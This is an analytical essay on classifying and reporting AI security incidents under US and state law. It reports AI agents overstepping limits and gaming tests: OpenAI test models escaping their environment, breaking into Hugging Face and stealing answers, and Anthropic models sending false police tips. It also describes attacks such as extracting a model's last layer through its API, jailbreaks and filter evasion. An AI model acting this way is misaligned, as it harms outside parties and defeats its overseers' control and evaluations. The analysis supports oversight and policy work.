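Ordinary users may be harmed in less obvious ways. Tom's Hardware reports a later claim by Anthropic that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If those requests came from Moonshot's own customers, an American company was receiving their prompts, perhaps without their knowledge. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to counter distillation by subtly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers, but an honest customer who was wrongly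 flagged would then get worse answers and have no way of telling.

### Queries that recover parameters

A distilled model imitates another model's behaviour with its own parameters, but an endpoint can also expose part of the original model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers extracted the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through their endpoints for less than $20.

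The attack uses a fact about how language models end their calculations. A model turns a prompt p into a list of h internal numbers, g(p), and multiplies that list by a table of weights, W, to get a score for each of the l tokens in its vocabulary:

scores = W · g(p)

The vocabulary size, l, is much larger than the length of the internal list, h. In the smallest LLaMA model, for example, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so each answer has 32,000 scores that can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. Once an attacker has the scores for more than h different prompts, each new set is a combination of earlier ones, and the point where this starts reveals h. On an open model whose h is 2,048, the method gave 2,047.

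Further algebra on the same scores recovers W · G, where G is an unknown transformation. The researchers prove that queries of this kind cannot reveal W exactly. Commercial endpoints did not return all the scores, but some returned enough partial information for the team to reconstruct them. For OpenAI's larger gpt-3.5-turbo, the team recovered only h and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost less than $2,000.

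The last layer is a small part of a model, and nobody can run a model with it alone. In the smallest LLaMA, it has about 131 million parameters, or roughly 2 percent of the total. The attack mainly exposes secret information about the model's size, so it doesn't fit neatly under either of the American definitions of weights discussed earlier. Two percent of a model falls well short of the House bill's requirement that the material be "sufficient to reproduce" it. California's wording covers even a single parameter, but the attacker holds W · G, whose numbers may all differ from the original ones.

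Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before extracting layers from its models, and deleted the data afterwards. They also told every service they knew to be vulnerable about the attack, and OpenAI and Google changed their endpoints to make it harder. Without approval, the same queries would have been an attempt to steal a trade secret, even though the endpoint would have responded in the same way.

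*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, dated August 2026, concerned the encrypted reasoning that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return to customers. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers got weaker models from the same companies to write out this reasoning in plain text, but could no longer do so after the companies had acknowledged their report. The method does not recover model parameters, but a rival could train on the reasoning. The researchers ran their tests in early July, when OpenAI saw the first requests of a campaign that it later blamed on people linked to Moonshot. A provider may not be able to tell such research from such a campaign using a log entry alone.

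### Is a customer who breaks the terms an intruder?

Using a stolen key is plainly unauthorised, regardless of what the thief does with it. Microsoft sued three people who had used stolen access but did not appear to have made any prohibited content. Its claim against them under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on how they got in. By contrast, a customer who uses his own key to make prohibited images is entitled to connect but breaks the rules by making them.

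A customer who ignores an operator's conditions of service is arguably an intruder, because the operator never agreed to that use. The federal definition of an incident also covers violations of acceptable-use policies.

A policy violation can be an incident worth recording without being an intrusion. Microsoft's code of conduct tells business customers to test their applications thoroughly and establish "feedback channels". If every breach of the terms made access unauthorised, a company that did not set up a feedback channel would be in the same position as Storm-2139. Microsoft does not treat its customers that way. When it confirms abuse, it emails the customer, usually offers a chance to explain or fix the problem, and suspends the account if the abuse is severe or continues.

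American courts have also been wary of treating written rules as access barriers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer had not exceeded his authorised access when he searched a database he was entitled to use, even though his department prohibited searches for that purpose. The Court left open whether a contract or policy alone can put part of a computer off limits. A December 2025 copyright ruling points the same way. Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* explains that a New York judge held that crawling a website in violation of its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may collect, does not break the rule against circumventing technical protections. The decision helped OpenAI as a collector of other people's pages, but the same reasoning could work against a developer that wants to treat its own terms of service as a barrier.

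Opening an account with false details falls between using a stolen API key and breaking the terms of service. The operator granted the access, but to a person who does not exist or whom it would have turned away. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this "unauthorized access", which seems a fair description when the users are companies in a country where the developer sells no access. But many people give a false name only to protect their privacy, and their use would not ordinarily be considered a break-in. The deciding question is whether the operator would have refused them if it had known the truth.

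Operators could abuse even that test by turning every rule into a condition of entry. An operator might ask customers at sign-up to promise never to build a competing product, and anyone who later built one would retroactively become an intruder. The test should therefore cover only conditions that the operator checks or enforces, such as a customer's country or membership of an approved group. On this view, the people who guessed the address of Mythos Preview were unauthorised even if the contractor's login was genuine, because Anthropic had restricted the model to selected organisations, which did not include them.

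### Is distillation exfiltration?

Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes distillers as trying to "exfiltrate" data from American models. The word fits the purpose of distillation, which is to obtain abilities that someone else paid a great deal to develop. The developer may not care much whether a rival copied a file or sent 13 million prompts if the resulting model is nearly as good as the original.

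Training a model on another model's answers, known as distillation, is not exfiltration, because exfiltration is unauthorised copying and the operator itself sends an endpoint's visible answers to the customer. The distilled model has different parameters, may lack many of the original's abilities, and cost its maker money to train. The operator can also close the accounts halfway through, while a thief who has copied a complete set of weights needs nothing more from the developer. If a regulator counted both as exfiltration, readers of its statistics could not tell whether "three cases of exfiltration" meant that three copies of a frontier model were outside their developers' control.

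Critics also object that the accusers built their own models on other people's work. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Computer Weekly points out that the same American firms face accusations of training on material they had no permission to use. This does not excuse using false accounts, but it makes it difficult for a developer to argue that training on its outputs against its stated wishes is theft while training on a newspaper's articles against the newspaper's stated wishes is fair.

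Hidden reasoning is a harder case than visible answers, because the developer never meant customers to read it. OpenAI said that the operators in July had not broken its encryption, compromised a database or gained direct access to stored conversations, but they could have obtained confidential material without doing any of these things. Under the federal definition of confidentiality, encryption is an authorised restriction on access, whether an attacker breaks it or gets a model to undo it. Extracting hidden reasoning should therefore count as a loss of confidentiality. It seems unlikely to count as exposure of weights under the House bill, though a lawyer might argue that enough hidden reasoning amounts to "internal artefacts" sufficient to substantially reproduce a model. The reasoning is a record of what the model did, and someone would still have to train a new model on it.

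A separate category for distillation would need its own threshold, and the number of exchanges would be a poor basis for it. A threshold of one million would cover Moonshot and MiniMax but not DeepSeek, whose 150,000 exchanges were partly an attempt to collect step-by-step reasoning. A large legitimate customer could exceed it in a week. False identities and coordinated activity across accounts are better signs, although only the operator can see them, and only if it is willing to look for them.

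### Is a jailbreak an incident, a vulnerability or ordinary misuse?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Jailbreaking is arguably misuse, because the person often has a valid account and has only asked for something forbidden. Microsoft offers customers an optional filter that flags jailbreak attempts, and its abuse monitoring looks for customers who repeatedly break the rules. If operators had to report every attempt, the authorities would receive reports of mostly harmless attempts and would struggle to find the dangerous ones.

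Security researchers have reason to call a jailbreak a vulnerability, because a reliable one is a weakness in the product that other people can reuse and the developer can try to fix. The team that recovered encrypted reasoning in 2026 reported its method privately, and OpenAI confirmed and fixed the flaw, much as a software company would. Jailbreaks differ from ordinary software flaws, however. A jailbreak may work only once in fifty tries, and training a model to resist one wording may leave it open to another, so a developer can seldom be confident that it has fixed the problem.

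Microsoft also pleaded in its lawsuit that bypassing its content filters was unlawful circumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, because the filters control access to its copyrighted software. The defendants' tool recorded which prompts the filters rejected, which helped them find ways around the filters. But the case also involves stolen keys, so even a win for Microsoft might not settle whether a paying customer who persuades a model to drop its refusals violates the Act. Copyright law would also be an odd way to decide that question, because the people who need protection from fake sexual images do not own the filter software.

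The three labels are compatible because they apply to different things. The technique is a vulnerability, and an attempt to use it against the operator's rules is misuse. The attempt becomes an incident if it produces what the safeguard was meant to prevent. On this approach, a student who gets a chatbot to swear has misused it, and the developer need not tell anyone. If someone uses the same technique to obtain working instructions for a weapon, or another customer's data, the developer has an incident, even if the account was paid for and the prompt was short.

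This approach works poorly for a jailbreak that defeats nearly all of a capable model's safeguards but that nobody has yet used for harm. Under these definitions it is only a vulnerability, but once the method is public, every customer has something close to the unprotected model that a thief of the weights would have. The developer can still filter requests and close accounts, but it may have only hours to do so. Other developers whose models fall to the same method will want to know before it spreads.

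## Incidents in which the model is the intruder

In October 2026, three US agencies defined a kind of incident in which the model itself crosses a boundary that its operator set. Unlike the thefts, distillation and jailbreaks described so far, such an incident does not require a person who wants something from the model. In several cases that year, a model also reached other organisations, and at least two of those organisations heard about it from the developer more than two months later.

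### The agencies' definitions

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own to pursue a goal. "Super intelligence", or SI, here means AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, an executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications and non-statutory documents. An "SI control incident" is therefore an AI control incident, and the name does not imply that the system is smarter than people.

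In a control incident, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these, explicitly or implicitly, to define the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The incident may happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

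"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take the action. The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if it obeys commands hidden in a web page (prompt injection), and they treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model the same way. The earlier example, in which a poisoned agent sent a customer's files to an attacker, would therefore be a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident, even though neither the customer nor the developer wanted the agent to send them.

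The agencies classify an incident as a cybersecurity incident when a system or its information is the target, and as a control incident when the AI system is the source. Existing guidance covered only the first class well. In the presentation *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (May 2026), Nelson listed roles that AI can play in an incident and marked "victim or target" as the one that fits the working definition NIST shares with CISA.

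The NSA's press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" that agents take outside the user's intent (NSA, 2026). An agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a test network would meet the formal definition but perhaps not this one. An agent that obeys a prompt injection acts outside the user's intent, so it would meet the press release's definition but not the formal one. Companies will therefore get different incident totals depending on which definition they use.

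The formal definition still leaves some doubt about what counts as an instruction, because operators usually give an agent a goal and let it choose the steps. The sensible reading is that an operator directs what it asked for and what it could reasonably expect the agent to do to get it, since if setting a goal counted as directing every step, almost nothing an agent did would be uninstructed. An operator that told an agent to succeed by any means, without limits, would have a weaker claim that the agent had acted without instruction.

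### Where the two classes overlap

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal copies weights from a developer's server | Yes | No |
| An agent obeys a hidden command on a web page and sends out customers' files | Yes | No, because an adversary directed it |
| During a test, an agent breaks into another company's servers without instruction | Yes | Yes |
| An agent whose task is to fill in a practice form submits a real one | Doubtful | Yes, if significant |
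| An agent makes a large payment that its operator had not authorised | Doubtful | Yes |
| Staff stop an agent just before it makes that payment | Doubtful | Near-miss |

Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Nobody's data leaked, so a breach-notification law would not have applied, even though the model had left its task and entered a government process.

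The table marks three events as doubtful because the federal definition of an incident also covers policy violations. An agent that makes a forbidden payment has presumably broken one of its operator's policies, which might make the payment a cybersecurity incident too. The agencies quote this definition but give unauthorised financial transactions as an example outside the cyber domain. They seem to assume that acceptable-use policies apply only to a system's users, which is how most companies wrote them. A company that rewrites its policy to cover agents may turn most of its control incidents into cybersecurity incidents.

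### A model that copies its own weights

The agencies advise developers to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Self-exfiltration occurs when a model copies its own weights out of its holder's systems without instruction. It belongs to both classes of incident, because the model is the source and its weights are the target.

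The classification depends on who caused the transfer and where the weights went. If an outsider uses a prompt injection to make the model send them its weights, the incident is theft, not a control incident. If the model copies itself to another server inside the company, there is no exposure, because no outsider has the weights. It is still a control incident, and possibly a serious one, because the second copy may be running where nobody is recording what it does.

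If the model copies itself to a rented server outside the company, it would be safest to treat this as exfiltration, even if no person has looked at the copy. Unlike an ordinary theft, this might be reversible, because the copy may have no human owner and the hosting company can delete it. Deletion works only if the developer finds the server before anyone else does, so there is good reason to tell the hosting company at once.

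Self-exfiltration is also hard to classify under laws that assume a thief. The House bill discussed earlier would require reports of stolen weights, and a developer might argue that a model cannot steal itself. The bill's phrase "materially compromised" would probably cover the event anyway, but it would be safer to refer to unauthorised copying without specifying who or what did it.

### The Hugging Face incident

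The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The models left the test environment and searched other organisations' systems for the answers to the test. OpenAI had instructed them to attack, but only within the test, so on any reasonable reading it had not instructed the attack on Hugging Face.

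Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates from Hugging Face's later timeline. The first recorded action was on 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

Hugging Face told the public three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets. It made a stronger claim about its published software, which it had checked and verified was clean. It had informed law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

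Hugging Face did not know which model the agents ran on. It suggested a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one and referred to "the attacker" throughout, which was reasonable on the evidence it had. A control incident differs from an ordinary attack in whether anyone instructed the agents, and the victim usually cannot see that. On 16 July only OpenAI could have established it, and it did not yet know that its models were involved.

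Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that same day, apparently to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 19 July OpenAI found signs of an attack in its own systems and began revoking credentials. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

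OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July that its models were responsible. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned a more capable unreleased model, and said the models had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. It also said its security team had discovered the activity "internally" but gave no date, so a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had noticed the attack while it was happening. A week later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) still listed the date of discovery among the things nobody outside OpenAI knew for certain.

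Later reports suggested that the incident was wider than it first appeared, but that the damage at Hugging Face was narrower. Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. According to Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the test. The only customer records they read were operational metadata tied to search queries. This answered the question Hugging Face had left open on 16 July.

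On 28 July, OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly but did not name them. One company, Modal Labs, which runs customers' code on its own servers, identified itself and said that the agents had reached its systems, as Forlini reports. Hugging Face then amended its account to explain that the agents had reached one of Modal's customers and that Modal's infrastructure was not compromised. For a day or so, it was publicly unclear who the second victim was.

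OpenAI's August technical report described earlier events. Agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they had compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Under the October definitions, the May activity looks like at least a near-miss, and the outage may itself have been a control incident. A duty to report near-misses might have led OpenAI to alert an authority before 9 July, but only if the company had understood at the time what was happening.

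Whether any frontier AI law required OpenAI to report the attack is a separate question, and so is whether OpenAI committed a crime. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged the company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compares the attack with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The comparison is not exact, because Robert Morris wrote his 1988 program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI says it built its test environment to keep the models in. The agencies' word "uninstructed" describes that difference, but they did not choose it to decide who is liable.

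### Late to notice and late to tell

A developer may tell an affected organisation late because it did not notice what its agent had done, or because it noticed and did not report it. Better monitoring is the remedy for the first kind of delay. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second kind, unless the deadline is counted from when the incident happens rather than when the developer discovers it.

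The TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* gives figures for three other cases from 2026. Its writer co-founded Mitiga, a security company. The figures come without the underlying documents, so the table includes only what the published accounts state or what follows from them.

| Affected organisation | Agent's action | Developer noticed | Developer told the organisation |
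|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | 19 July | 20 July, when Hugging Face already knew of the attack |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | About 28 September | Early October |
| Services Australia (Medicare portal) | Date not given | Date not given | 84 days after the breach |
| Three companies that Gemini breached | May | Date not given | Date not given; Google confirmed the breaches after about four months |

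The Philadelphia case is the only one of the last three in which the delay can be split into the time taken to detect the incident and the time taken to report it. A model that Anthropic was testing sent the city's police a false tip. TechRadar dates the tip to 18 July and says it went undetected for 72 days, which puts the detection on 28 September. Hoefer independently places the detection in late September and the notice to the police in early October. Anthropic therefore took about ten weeks to notice the tip and probably less than two weeks to tell the police. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of detection would have set a deadline of 1 October, and "early October" is too vague to show whether Anthropic would have met it.

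The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. They had no reason to separate detection from reporting, since a false lead wastes the same amount of a detective's time whichever one is slow. But the distinction matters a great deal to anyone writing a rule. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded to Anthropic's disclosures by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer reports. If "immediately" means on discovery, full compliance would have shortened the delay by only a few days out of more than seventy, because most of it came before discovery.

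OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare portal breach, but that figure does not show when OpenAI discovered the breach. Discovering it on the first day and saying nothing for 12 weeks would be a serious failure of candour, while discovering it on day 83 would be a failure of monitoring followed by a prompt report.

Google's four months are even harder to interpret, because the public confirmation in September doesn't show when Google told the three companies about the breaches. It may have told them privately in June, or told them nothing until September. A company that wants credit for telling victims early should publish the date it told them, along with the dates of the event and its discovery.

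Hugging Face found its intruder without help because a break-in disturbs systems that a security team monitors. A false tip or a visa application arrives through normal channels and looks like any other. The recipient may never suspect that an AI agent sent it, so it relies on the developer to tell it far more than the victim of an intrusion does. Control incidents that are not cybersecurity incidents may therefore stay hidden for longer, though they may also do less damage on average.

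Long delays also destroy evidence. Companies typically keep their logs for 90 days, according to TechRadar. If Services Australia did the same, it had six days left to save its logs of the breach when OpenAI's notice arrived. A company notified after four months would have no logs of the breach left to compare with the developer's account.

### What the guidance offers the organisations that agents reach

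The TechRadar writer objects that the agencies wrote their guidance for laboratories rather than for the organisations that the laboratories' agents break into. By his count, four developers disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and about half of these reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test agents, although the agencies say it may also apply to companies that deploy them. CISA has described the intended users even more narrowly, as those working particularly with "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

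He is right that the document is addressed to laboratories, but it can still protect other people. According to the National Law Review's summary, under the eighth practice developers should notify parties whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. Developers should also give those parties' security teams timelines and transcripts of what the agent did. In the Hugging Face case, this would cover Hugging Face and the owners of the four other accounts. The transcripts may be more useful than the notice, because the victim's logs record what happened to its systems but not why.

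If that summary follows the official wording closely, the practice leaves a gap. It refers to systems that an agent compromised or exploited, which describes a break-in. The State Department said nobody had compromised its systems, and the Philadelphia police only received a message. Perhaps an agent "exploits" a tip line by sending it a falsehood, but that is not what the word usually means. The wording fits even less well for a person whom a false tip accused of a crime, since no system of theirs was involved. The agencies defined control incidents broadly enough to include unauthorised communications with outsiders, so the practice on affected parties ought to extend to anyone who received those communications or suffered from them.

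TechRadar points out that under practice 6.4 the developer revokes only the credentials it controls, so a notified victim still has to revoke the rest and search for anything the agent left behind. The victim may also have to notify its own customers. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, now asks organisations whether their response plans specify whom to call, what to request and what they owe customers if a vendor's internal test breaches their systems.

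Participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms would help a bank that buys agents from a developer, but not an organisation with no contract, such as a police department that receives a tip from a model it has never used. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up channels through which affected third parties can report an incident. These channels help only if the third party can work out that an AI agent was responsible and which company was running it.

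## What the frontier AI laws require

The practices NIST, the NSA and CISA published for control incidents are voluntary. Binding duties to report AI incidents come from the EU's AI Act and from three American state laws on "frontier" models, the largest general-purpose ones. All three state laws mention the theft of weights, but they require a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. In Europe, a code that several of the largest developers have signed gives them five days to report a theft, whether or not it harms anyone.

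### Who must report, and from when

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, 2026).

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. The official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and postpones only the published safety framework and the annual audits to 2028, so the duty to report incidents begins in 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* supports this reading, but the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* dates the reporting duty to 1 January 2028. In December 2026, only California's reporting duty is in force, and the other two are weeks away.

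All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large" frontier developer and has extra duties. Frontier developers of any size must report incidents.

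These definitions exclude many of the companies that lose AI assets. A hospital that trains a small adapter for someone else's model has used nowhere near 10^26 operations itself. Fireworks AI does not become a frontier developer by storing its customers' models, nor does Mercor by supplying data. If an intruder takes a frontier model from a hosting company, the model's developer has the duty to report, and it may know only what the host tells it.

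New York's RAISE Act is slightly narrower than California's SB 53. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research by universities (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident". *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds, and New York and Illinois copied the definition almost word for word. The statutes do not use the names in the left-hand column.

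| Kind | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A "catastrophic risk" materialises | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
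| Deception | A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | None |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table, in a single incident, in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It could also evade the control of its developer or user.

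The deception category excludes deceptive behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, a developer that tested its models for deception would have to report every test that elicited it.

The harm thresholds cover some minor injuries but exclude some large financial losses. The weights category has no minimum severity, so a developer must report a weight theft that leads to one broken wrist. The developer would not have to report the theft if criminals used the stolen model to commit a $900 million fraud, because nobody suffered a bodily injury and the loss is below the $1 billion threshold. Even a $2 billion fraud might not be reportable if the criminals directed the model throughout, because the catastrophe category covers theft by a model only when no human meaningfully supervises it.

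SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers has a second definition of a critical safety incident, which adds "damage to, or loss of, property" to the weights category. This definition helps determine which employees the chapter protects and does not widen the company's duty to report. Readers who rely on summaries can easily get the definitions wrong. Gluck's otherwise useful chart, for example, adds loss of property to the loss-of-control category, although none of the three statutes includes it there.

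New York's legislature first passed a broader reporting requirement. It would have given companies 72 hours to report a known critical harm or an incident that showed an increased risk of one, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The theft of a highly capable model could have met that test on the day it happened. The replacement text, from an Assembly bill introduced in January (New York State Assembly, 2026), repealed the earlier article and adopted California's definition.

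### A silent theft, step by step

Suppose an intruder copies the complete weights of a frontier model on 1 March 2027, when all three laws are in force. The developer's investigators confirm the theft on 10 March. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the copy.

The theft is an unauthorised exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but it falls outside the weights category because it has not resulted in death or bodily injury.

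The theft of a model's weights is probably not a catastrophe under these laws, because the loss has to arise from something the model does, and here a human intruder did everything. The developer also still has its own copy, so it would have to argue that it lost the value of keeping the weights secret. It could not count a fall in its share price, since the laws exclude the loss of value of equity. There are some grounds for the opposite reading. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "storage" of a model as well as its use, which suggests that the drafters had theft in mind. All three laws also define property to include intangible property, and the weights of a leading model could be worth more than $1 billion.

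Loss of control is undefined. A developer whose model is on a criminal's server has arguably lost control of it, but that category also requires death or bodily injury. The deception category does not apply because the model deceived nobody. The developer therefore has nothing to report on 10 March under any of the three laws.

Suppose that in June a criminal uses the stolen copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies as a result. The theft has arguably resulted in a death, although none of the laws defines how direct the connection must be. The developer has to discover the connection before it can report it, and the hospital may not know that the attacker used an AI model at all. If nobody works out which model the attacker used, no report is ever due. If the police tell the developer about the connection on 20 September, reports are due in New York and Illinois by 23 September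 and in California by 5 October, more than six months after the developer confirmed the theft.

Other parts of the laws limit what a developer can do after a silent theft. A large frontier developer must publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights. If the framework says that no single employee can download a complete model, and a thief does so through one employee's account, the Attorney General could seek a penalty for the violation. A developer could also commit in its framework to reporting every theft of weights. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) describes such commitments as legally binding in California, but the law does not require a developer to make this one.

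The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. After 10 March the developer could stay silent publicly about the theft, but it would probably break the law if it assured the public that its most dangerous model had never left its systems.

An employee may be free to report the theft of a model even when the company has no duty to report it. California and Illinois protect employees who work on catastrophic risks if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger to the public from such a risk. A security engineer who reports the theft of a model capable of helping with biological weapons would have a fair claim to that protection. New York's act has no such provision, according to Gluck.

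### Deadlines

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts at | Discovery | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
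| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's law starts the reporting deadline when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it has a reasonable belief that one has, and does not say which governs. The sensible reading is that the deadline runs from whichever comes first. A company usually has a reasonable belief before it makes a formal determination, so if the determination controlled, the company could postpone the deadline by delaying its decision, and the reference to reasonable belief would have almost no effect. Illinois avoided the problem by using reasonable belief alone.

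California's deadline runs from "discovery", which is a vaguer starting point, but a few hours' doubt matters less when the developer has 15 days to report. From January 2027, a developer that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadlines.

The 24-hour rule applies only when the imminent danger comes from an event that already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose the developer learns that whoever stole its model plans to attack a water plant tomorrow. Read literally, the rule does not apply, because the theft has not injured anyone yet and so is not a critical safety incident. The rule would apply once someone had been injured, if more injuries were likely to follow.

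California has an argument against this reading. The legislature instructed courts to construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings refer to telling the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". A court might therefore extend the 24-hour rule to a theft that is about to cause an injury, but it would find it much harder to use the same instruction to remove the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from the definition. Any sensible company would call the police about the water plant without waiting for a court to decide, but the rule should explicitly require it to.

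When the rule applies, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency. This authority may not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

### What a report contains and who reads it

The reporting forms require only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could provide all four in a paragraph. It does not have to say how it detected the incident, who was affected, what it has done in response or which logs it searched. If it learns more, it may file an amended report but does not have to. After the first Fireworks intrusion, the company's early account of the damage turned out to be too optimistic, and under these laws a frontier developer in that position could leave its first report uncorrected.

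The reports are exempt from the states' public-records laws. The agencies can pass them to other parts of government, and California and Illinois must "strongly consider" any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security when they do. New York's office may consider those risks but does not have to. Each state will publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

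These laws require a developer to report incidents to the agencies, but not to notify those affected or publish the information. If a frontier model breaks into a company's servers, the company has no right under these laws to hear about it from the developer. The company can submit its own report, since the public may use the same forms as developers. However, the agencies must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

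Only a state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, and only against a large frontier developer. Smaller developers have the same duty to report but face no penalty under these provisions if they fail to. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue, so one that expects a report to embarrass it might prefer paying the penalty to reporting. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York also lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A developer sued over stolen weights would presumably argue that the thief was responsible.

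### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Only California's law was in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. That month, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the think tank LawAI, concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the attack arguably did not meet the definition that the three states share.

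The three categories that require harm do not apply. The agents came closest to the catastrophe category because they engaged in two of the three kinds of conduct it covers, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading their developer's control. But the harm was far below the threshold of 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The loss-of-control category would have required a bodily injury. The remaining category is deception, which the developer must report only if all of its elements are present.

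One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Arnold and Llerena think it may have, because the agents bypassed restrictions and then tried to complete OpenAI's test with stolen answers. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that the agents simply used every available means to solve the task. Public accounts at the time did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

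The deception must also have been used to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. Neither part of the attack clearly meets both conditions. The agents escaped their test environment by exploiting an unknown software flaw, which defeated OpenAI's controls but was not clearly deception. Submitting stolen answers was closer to deception, because OpenAI would have taken a high score as evidence of skill, but the purpose was to pass the test, not to escape supervision.

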